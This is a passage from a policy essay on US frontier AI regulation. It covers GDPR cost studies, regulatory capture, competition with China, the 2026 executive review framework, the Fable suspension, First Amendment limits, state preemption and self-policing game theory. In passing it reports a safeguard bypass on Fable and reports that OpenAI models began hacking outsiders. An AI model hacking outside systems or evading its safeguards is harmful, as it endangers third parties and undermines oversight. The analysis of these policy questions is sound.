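Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared presumably had little value, and some may have left because they misused data. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. Using a model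 of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

Investors seem to have reacted too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals for young technology companies in the European Union and the United States. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law, so some investment could have returned later.

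A third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), examined the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, including Google's and Facebook's, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were most active.

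These studies are a serious warning about broad AI laws. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' data, including very small ones, and a law that required every business to assess its AI for bias would have a similar reach. Colorado passed a law roughly like this in 2024, and its governor, Jared Polis, warned that it would create a complex compliance regime.

A law about frontier models, by contrast, would cover perhaps a dozen companies, none of them much like a two-person app developer. It would not directly apply to the thousands of firms that build products on their models, though those firms could still face higher costs if the large companies raised prices or released fewer models for free. The GDPR studies don't show how large that effect would be, because they measured what happened to small firms that had to obey the law themselves.

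Some supporters of regulation deny that it conflicts with innovation. Branch (2025), writing to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, called the supposed conflict between regulation and competitiveness a "false premise". Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told a House panel in September 2026 that effective governance does not slow innovation (Revell, 2026). Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to features of the EU's AI Act meant to help small firms, such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. These features may well help, but Eguiluz and Laukyte argue from the law's design and do not measure its results. The GDPR figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that rules never cost anything. A narrow rule is easier to defend if its supporters admit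 that it has a cost and show who pays it.

### Who asks for regulation, and why

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, to those firms' advantage. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), and applied to AI it goes like this:

1. A few companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while each member of the public gains or loses very little.
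2. The companies will therefore put far more effort into shaping the rule.
3. What an established industry most wants from government is protection from new competitors.
4. The leading AI companies are asking for regulation.

The conclusion is that new AI rules would protect those companies more than they protected the public.

A rule that moved $1 billion a year from consumers to four companies would give each company an average of $250 million, a strong reason to lobby for it. It would cost each of America's roughly 130 million households less than $8, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist to oppose it. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks threatened railways' business more, as one would expect if the limits depended on the strength of each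 lobby and not just the condition of the roads.

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. The proposal looked like a textbook case of regulatory capture, since OpenAI was then well ahead of most of its rivals and a licence is permission to enter a market. A company that gave its models away would have found it especially hard to get a licence, because it could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Licensing also gives officials power over who may develop AI, which worries civil libertarians even when no company benefits. Thierer (2024) argued in a statement to another House subcommittee that the government's 436 existing departments should have a chance to deal with AI before Congress added a licensing regime.

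Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and his threshold would have exempted most of them. Christina Montgomery, the IBM executive who testified beside him, opposed a new agency, which suggests that established companies do not always want regulation that could keep out competitors.

The objection came up again in September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei said that AI development should slow. Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, told reporters he was wary of big businesses that want "to leverage big government to suppress competition", and said that protecting AI for good requires more than one option. Troy Downing of Montana questioned the executives' sincerity, saying that any of them could stop the work in their own companies, "so there's something else going on there". The companies reply that if they stopped alone, their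 rivals would overtake them. Knott's concern would apply even if every executive were sincere, because a sincere request can still lead to a rule that shuts out competitors. Downing's doubts would matter more if the companies' word were the only evidence of danger, but Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Conservative commentators developed Knott's theme. Bolt (2026) warned in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation could cement the largest companies' dominance. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics suspected the safety campaign was designed to push aside American companies that favour open-source models. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" was too kind a word, because it implies that somebody else made the rules,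 when big business originated them.

### What the companies lobbied for

If the companies wanted regulation to keep rivals out, we would expect them to have supported it when it was about to become law. The table lists some of their main positions. The earliest became public when *Time* magazine obtained documents about OpenAI's lobbying in Europe.

| Date | Position | Would it have kept new rivals out? |
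|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk | No |
| May 2023 | Altman asked the Senate for licensing of the most powerful models | Possibly, depending on the threshold |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version | No, for the opponents; little, for Anthropic, as the bill covered only very expensive models |
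| March 2025 | OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws | No |
| May 2025 | Altman told the Senate that vetting models before release would be "disastrous" | No |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53 | Little, as smaller developers have lighter duties |
| June 2026 | Altman asked Congress to fund testing but not to require approval | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements | It depends on the details |

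This record does not fit the simple version of the theory. OpenAI supported licensing when no bill was close to passing, and it opposed SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI were all seeking greater government oversight, as ABC News reported, but they knew that the president was leading the opposition to it. A cynic could say that companies risk little by asking for a law that will not pass. Their conduct in 2027 will be a better test, because a Democratic Congress may come closer to passing one.

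The record fits another kind of capture more closely. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A company that succeeds at this gets a rule it can easily obey, along with the public's trust. California's law has some of these features, since the companies write their own frameworks and the fines are small. The evidence so far gives more reason to worry that captured rules will be too weak for large companies than that they will be too strict for small ones, which is the usual free-market warning. Leaving the companies alone would not solve that problem.

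If critics treat a company's support for a bill as a sign of capture and its opposition as a sign that the bill is too burdensome, they can fault any bill regardless of its content. The bill's text is better evidence, because readers can check which companies it covers, whether it exempts existing models but not new ones, and whether a newcomer could meet its requirements at a reasonable cost.

A rule can also help established companies and still be worth having. In 2007 the toy maker Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with strict lead limits and a requirement that outside laboratories test children's products. Mattel could spread the cost of testing over huge production runs, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission later let it use its own laboratories. Makers of wooden toys in small workshops feared that the tests would ruin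 them. The law therefore gave an advantage to a company whose failures had helped bring it about, which looks like a severe case of regulatory capture. But lead damages children's brains, and few people would want to abolish the limits because Mattel benefited from them. In 2011 Congress relaxed the testing requirements for the smallest manufacturers and kept the limits.

Stigler's theory of regulatory capture also applies to the alternatives to new regulation. When companies police themselves, the industry writes the rules without needing to capture a regulator. Lobbyists can influence hearings too, since they often suggest the witnesses. The theory is a good reason to distrust whoever writes the rules, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer hearings to a statute.

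### Would rules hand the lead to China?

In September 2026, while AI executives were calling for a slowdown, President Trump warned that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to FOX News Radio's *Business Rundown* (2026). Thierer made a fuller case in his 2024 statement, saying that if a Chinese company had launched something like ChatGPT first, it would have been a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Like Cruz, he credits light regulation for America's success, noting that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that few people could name one from Europe. He also argues in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that no major power will restrict its own AI development while its adversaries advance.

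The argument holds only if rules slow American companies enough to matter and China does not face a similar delay, and people often assume both.

How much a rule reduces the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American companies are six months ahead and both countries are progressing at the same speed. A review that holds up every release by one month, while the next model is already in training, shortens the lead to five months and leaves it there. A rule that slows American research by 10 percent is much worse, because the lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and disappears after five years. A disclosure law probably wouldn't noticeably delay releases or slow research, but a limit on the computing power a company could use for research might slow it.

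Europe is weaker evidence than Thierer suggests. Google, Amazon and Facebook had become giants long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe's older data protection rules may have done some harm, but Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language and national law, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass security assessments and register their algorithms with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model under those rules in January 2025, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The shock that Thierer had imagined therefore came when the United States had no federal frontier safety law. DeepSeek's success makes it hard to maintain that any binding requirement before release prevents a country from competing. However, China's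 rules mostly address political content rather than catastrophic risk, and DeepSeek might have moved even faster without them.

Some rules might protect the American lead. If a Chinese group stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in that model, so a security standard that prevented the theft could help national security more than the resulting delay would hurt it. Export controls on chips are also binding rules, and many of the politicians who worry most about China support them.

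An accident could also set American companies back further than a rule would. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, wants Congress to act soon because he fears a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. After the real Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had shut all its reactors, although the accident had happened in Soviet Ukraine. (Obernolte also opposes excessive regulation, and he believes that this was all Trump meant when he dismissed the companies' warnings.)

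Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- the time between finishing a model and releasing it, at companies covered by California's law, before and after January 2026
- the share of researchers' time and computing power that those companies spend on compliance
- regular independent estimates of how many months separate the best American and Chinese models
- how Chinese companies catch up, whether by their own research, by smuggled chips, by copying the outputs of American models or by theft
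- whether China's government would accept matching limits if the United States proposed them

Congress could collect much of this information through hearings or a few subpoenas. A member who opposes a bill because of China could start by asking the companies how many days they have lost to California's law.

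## Limited-government objections: official discretion, speech and the states

Some supporters of limited government would object to new AI rules because the rules give power to officials, even if compliance cost nothing and no company gained an advantage. An agency that can block a model can delay a critic's product while approving a friend's, and the critic may never be able to prove why.

Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity then wondered whether officials would have licensed GIPPR, a conservative company's alternative to ChatGPT. EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, expected a licensing agency to favour the best-connected companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions would become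 "a tool of political power" for a later administration. These worries were mostly hypothetical until June 2026.

### A voluntary framework that few people have read

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. By its terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or give anyone a right to enforce in court.

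An earlier draft allowed 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of that version about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, phoned him. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry feared voluntary review would become licensing. Whether or not that fear was justified, a call from one person with access to the president was enough to stop a national policy in a morning.

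The administration finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. In November, officials refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement they made after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

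A developer outside the favoured group therefore cannot look up what would bring its model under review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system and lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models it covers and who has seen the text. The order also does not define "trusted partner". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that officials and a developer could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refusing the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but secrecy would make it hard to find out.

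The government can also use its purchasing to press companies to comply. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, expects agencies to prefer suppliers whose models have gone through the review, and perhaps later to require it. A federal security programme for cloud computing developed in a similar way, beginning as guidance, becoming a practical condition of selling to the government and only later entering a statute. Such terms can reach companies that never sign a federal contract, as with the Energy Department's clause on "unbiased AI", which binds subcontractors at every tier.

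### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, though Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

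*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts from Sacks and Anthropic. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

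Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger, but they can see how the government treated other companies. It reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. It had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when Trump told agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. A court later temporarily blocked both the label and the ban. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June letter a selective use of export controls against a disfavoured firm, while Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the motive is hard to tell. That uncertainty is part of the case against discretion, because a letter without standards gave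 officials no way to show they were acting in good faith, if they were.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, while saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had a strong reason to comply.

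### Would a statute limit officials more?

Rozenshtein, like Beier and MacCarthy, concludes that Congress should set standards and a process for restricting models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

But the Commerce Department was already acting under a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the act authorized the department's letter. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to all foreigners. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export law, and someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself. But the act also exempts most export decisions from the law normally used to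 challenge federal agencies in court. A vague statute with weak judicial review may limit officials very little, so its effect depends on which limits Congress writes into it.

| Limit on officials | The June letter | A statute that would limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None published | Names the dangerous ability and how much of it is too much |
| Notice | Took effect at once | A chance to respond first, except in an emergency |
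| Reasons | No details, according to Anthropic | Written findings that a judge can read, in private if necessary |
| Equal treatment | No similar order to rivals | The same test for every comparable model |
| Review | Narrow | A quick court decision, with the burden of proof on the government |

A statute with everything in the last column would have made the June letter much harder to send. It would still leave room for favouritism, since an official who disliked a company could ask it more questions or take longer to review its answers. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. The James Madison Institute's warning about later administrations therefore applies to a well-written licensing law too, although with less force than to the 2026 arrangement.

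A new law would also achieve little if it left the old powers alone, because an administration could keep using whichever power had the fewest limits. Conner proposes that any restriction on a model be subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps congressional override, whatever legal power the administration relies on. Congress could enact that part of the proposal without creating a licence. This new AI law would take power away from officials, so a consistent believer in limited government would have little reason to oppose it.

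Disclosure laws give officials less discretion than licensing does. An attorney general enforcing a disclosure law can still choose which company to sue, but cannot keep a model off the market by failing to act.

### Whether a model is speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that let censors ban a film and left the exhibitor to challenge the ban in court. The Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case. If releasing an AI model is speech, a licensing agency would probably have to meet the same requirements.

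The closest precedents come from an earlier fight over export controls. In the 1990s the government required a licence to post encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for copying DVDs, a third court held that the government may still regulate what code does.

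Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because people don't read them to learn what a programmer thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licence either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

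The law is also unclear on what models write. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech. By contrast, a company that sued over the Fable order in June 2026 argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions.

The speech objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. *Corley* suggests that the government has some freedom to regulate what a model does, such as by testing whether it can break into a power station. A rule about which political opinions a chatbot may express would almost certainly fail. Conner worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to those opinions as a condition of release. That would be the plainest violation of the First Amendment, but courts would be unlikely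 to hear about it because the demand was secret.

### Making a company publish

A disclosure law raises a different free-speech problem because it forces a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Court refused to apply that lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions.

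*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) poses a greater legal risk to AI laws. California had required large social-media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. An appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made the companies give opinions on contested subjects.

California's frontier AI law falls somewhere between these cases. A statement like "We tested the model for help with nerve agents in March" gives a fact about a product, while "The risk of catastrophe is low" is a judgment that experts dispute. But the company makes that judgment about its own product and in its own words, and it has little to do with politics. The duty to report incidents to the state looks safer still, since businesses have long had to report accidents to regulators.

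In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. It also sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in that case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither case is about safety frameworks. The Supreme Court has not said whether *Zauderer* extends from advertisements to technical reports, or whether a forecast of risk can count as factual.

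If the courts struck down public disclosure, a legislature could require confidential reports to an agency instead. Officials would then know more than the public, a result that civil libertarians who challenged the disclosure law would be unlikely to want.

### Pressure without a law

Some libertarians think hearings can do harm even though a committee, unlike a licensing agency, cannot order a company to do anything except answer. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Nick Gillespie describes how technology executives responded to congressional anger in 2018. He calls Mark Zuckerberg's new willingness to accept regulation a "capitulation" and recalls that platforms banned speakers such as Alex Jones, whom Congress could not lawfully have silenced. Will Duffield made a related argument for the Cato Institute in 2022, warning that officials could use threats to have speech removed when they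 had no power to ban it.

The Supreme Court first dealt with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban books, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was censorship, despite the polite wording.

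In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unlawful coercion, but said officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, as long as they do not use state power to punish its views. In 2025 an appeals court rejected the association's claim for damages against Vullo because it found that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

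Proving that pressure worked is also difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about the pandemic and elections. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had moderated such posts before the officials intervened and had their own reasons to continue, so the plaintiffs could not show that the officials were likely to cause them further harm. Customers of an AI company that quietly withdrew a feature after a hearing would face the same problem.

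Legislators are even harder to sue. The Speech or Debate Clause protects what a member says at a hearing, but not in press releases. A lone member also has less power to punish than a regulator does. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon to complain that it was promoting a book she accused of spreading misinformation about COVID-19. The book's authors and publisher sued, and an appeals court ruled in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) that her letter was probably persuasion, partly because she could not penalise Amazon by herself. A committee chair can put more pressure on a company, because a chair can issue subpoenas and has readier access to agency heads.

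These cases also protect only expression. A company that postponed a model to placate a chair would have no First Amendment claim unless releasing the model was speech. Most of the pressure that limited-government writers worry about is therefore lawful, and if anyone restrains it, it will have to be the committees themselves. Four questions help to tell an inquiry from coercion. The table applies them to two invented questions from a chair:

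- **Question A:** "How often did managers overrule staff who wanted to stop a test last year, and who approved each decision?"
- **Question B:** "Your chatbot calls my immigration bill cruel. Will you fix that by Friday, or should I have the Commerce Department review your export licences?"

| Test | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Would a truthful answer be enough? | Yes | No, the chair wants the product changed |
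| Does the chair threaten a penalty? | No, beyond the usual duty to answer | Yes |
| Is the penalty connected to the subject? | Not applicable | No, export licences have nothing to do with the chatbot's opinions |
| Could Congress require the change by law? | The chair asks for no change | No, the First Amendment forbids it |

Question A is an inquiry and Question B is coercion. A chair could still abuse Question A by putting it only to companies that had supported an opponent.

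"Hire an outside auditor or we will pass a law that makes you" falls in between. The chair is threatening the company, but only with a bill on the same subject, which Congress could lawfully enact. Most people would call that ordinary politics. A strict libertarian might still call it coercion, because the company gives way to a rule that nobody has voted for. That objection is a problem for anyone who offers hearings as the limited-government alternative to regulation, since the case for hearings rests partly on such threats.

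### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of limited government also disagree about whether to limit federal or state power over AI. Adam Thierer, who counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the country in 2025, wants Congress to preempt state rules for frontier models. He argues that the usual case for letting states experiment fails when one large state's rules bind everyone. A developer is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for California, so the state's rules would in effect become national policy. State officials also lack the classified information that federal officials can use to judge threats.

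Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposes that Congress pause new AI-specific rules for a limited time if it cannot agree on a national framework. Older laws would continue to apply. He cites two precedents, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access and a 2004 law that held back federal rules on private human spaceflight. The pause would give new companies room to grow and officials time to find out which problems need a law.

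In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that it would strip states of the power to protect their residents. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against copying singers' voices with AI, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

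The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because senators who liked the idea had no reason to vote for a measure that had already lost. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Governors signed all three state frontier safety laws after the Senate's vote. One of those governors was Kathy Hochul of New York, whom Thierer had quoted in September 2025 as worrying about states having different rules.

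Courts might not strike down state AI laws that burden developers in other states. Thierer argues that a state law can be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Congress can preempt state laws, but in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that simply told states not to allow sports betting. The Court contrasted that law with the one that deregulated airlines, which in effect gave airlines a right to be free of state rules on fares. A moratorium on state AI laws would be legally safest if it gave developers a similar right.

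Thierer's count of bills overstates the conflict between states for frontier developers. Most bills fail, and many of the rest deal with matters such as deepfakes or hiring. The three frontier laws are similar, so a company that complies with the strictest already meets most of the requirements of the others. His complaint applies better to laws on the use of AI, because a small firm that sells hiring software in twenty states might face twenty definitions of discrimination.

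Thierer's argument for learning can also support state rules. If nobody knows which rules work, letting three states try slightly different ones is a way to find out, and California's incident reports are a source of the knowledge that a pause is supposed to produce. Thierer could answer that these experiments affect people in the other 47 states, who never voted for them. That is a fair objection to a state licence that kept a model off the national market, but a weaker one to a duty to publish, which places very little burden on residents of other states and lets them read what is published.

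The events of June 2026 give people who most fear official discretion a reason to keep the states involved. Preemption would leave frontier AI to the same federal government that sent Anthropic the letter. If Congress passed no rules of its own, the secret framework would be most of what remained. State attorneys general can abuse their power too, but none of them can shut off a model worldwide.

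## Self-policing among rivals, and the smaller laws proposed to support it

In September 2026 Speaker Johnson said AI companies that think development is moving too fast should slow their own work without waiting for a law. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said, according to Roll Call. "If they want to slow it down, they should." Several chief executives had just said that the pace should slow, but they wanted the government to act.

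Johnson assumes that a company that wants to slow down can do so alone and withstand the losses, while the executives assume that it would lose so much to its rivals that no company will slow down unless all of them have to.

Johnson added that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would "lose our edge to China". This is hard to reconcile with his advice to the companies, since a company that slows down alone would presumably lose its edge too. A campaign called Team Human accepts the argument for both countries and companies and wants an international agreement to slow AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

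### What it costs to slow down alone

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down for safety work and racing ahead. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in billions of dollars.

| Company A | Company B | Profits if slowing alone loses | Profits if slowing alone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | A 8, B 8 | A 12, B 12 |
| Slows | Races | A 2, B 11 | A 6, B 11 |
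| Races | Slows | A 11, B 2 | A 11, B 6 |
| Races | Races | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |

If a company that slows down alone loses to its rival, company A earns $3 billion more by racing, whatever B does ($11 billion instead of $8 billion if B slows down, or $5 billion instead of $2 billion if B races). B faces the same choice, so both race and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An executive in that position can race while sincerely asking for a law against racing.

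The only change in the last column is that a company that slows down earns an extra $4 billion, because some customers prefer a careful supplier, its reputation improves and it avoids lawsuits. Slowing down now earns A $1 billion more than racing, whatever B does, so both companies slow down without a law. Johnson and the executives are in effect arguing about whether those benefits are worth more or less than $3 billion.

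Even if the executives are right that their rivals would overtake them, they could also be wrong that they need a law. In the last column, a company that slows down alone falls behind, earning 6 to its rival's 11, but it would have earned only 5 by racing. But the table leaves out harm to everyone else, so even companies that profit from caution may be less cautious than the public would like.

The evidence is mixed on which column is closer to the truth. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). But people who say this in a poll may still buy the most capable model.

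Investors seem fairly tolerant of caution. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But postponing a share sale doesn't necessarily slow research. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that OpenAI launched a batch of new products the same day, and that *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Competitive pressure might explain that, but so might carelessness.

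Basu calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Either Amodei thinks his company would lose too much by slowing down alone, or he is less keen to slow down than he says. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably estimated how many customers and how much revenue they would lose from a three-month delay. A committee could subpoena those estimates, which would be a better use of a hearing than asking the executives whether they are sincere.

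### Agreements between rivals

Companies that would lose by slowing down alone might still slow down together. They release new models every few months, so each can respond to a broken agreement by racing in the next round. Such a company gains $3 billion once by breaking the agreement ($11 billion instead of $8 billion), then loses $3 billion in every later round ($5 billion instead of $8 billion). Keeping the agreement is therefore worth more if the company expects more than one further round.

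Self-policing assumes that rivals will notice a breach, but a company can use a new model internally for months without releasing it. It also assumes that later rounds of competition will matter. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research may think one good lead will be permanent, and it would then have no reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. A concern for safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide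 for themselves that competition is harmful.

Agreements on how to test an AI model carry less antitrust risk, since courts weigh the benefits of shared standards against the harm to competition. But a company can still be liable for manipulating how a standard is set. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of a model building code.

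So Johnson's advice suits a company acting alone, but companies that followed it together could face antitrust cases. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as the sponsors of the 1994 video game bill proposed for ratings. The exemption would be a very small law, because it would permit agreements without requiring them. But executives allowed to meet about delays might also discuss prices, so Congress would probably want a government observer at the meetings.

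### The White House accord

The administration tried to make self-policing work through the accord of 29 September. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the White House lunch that day, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

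Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

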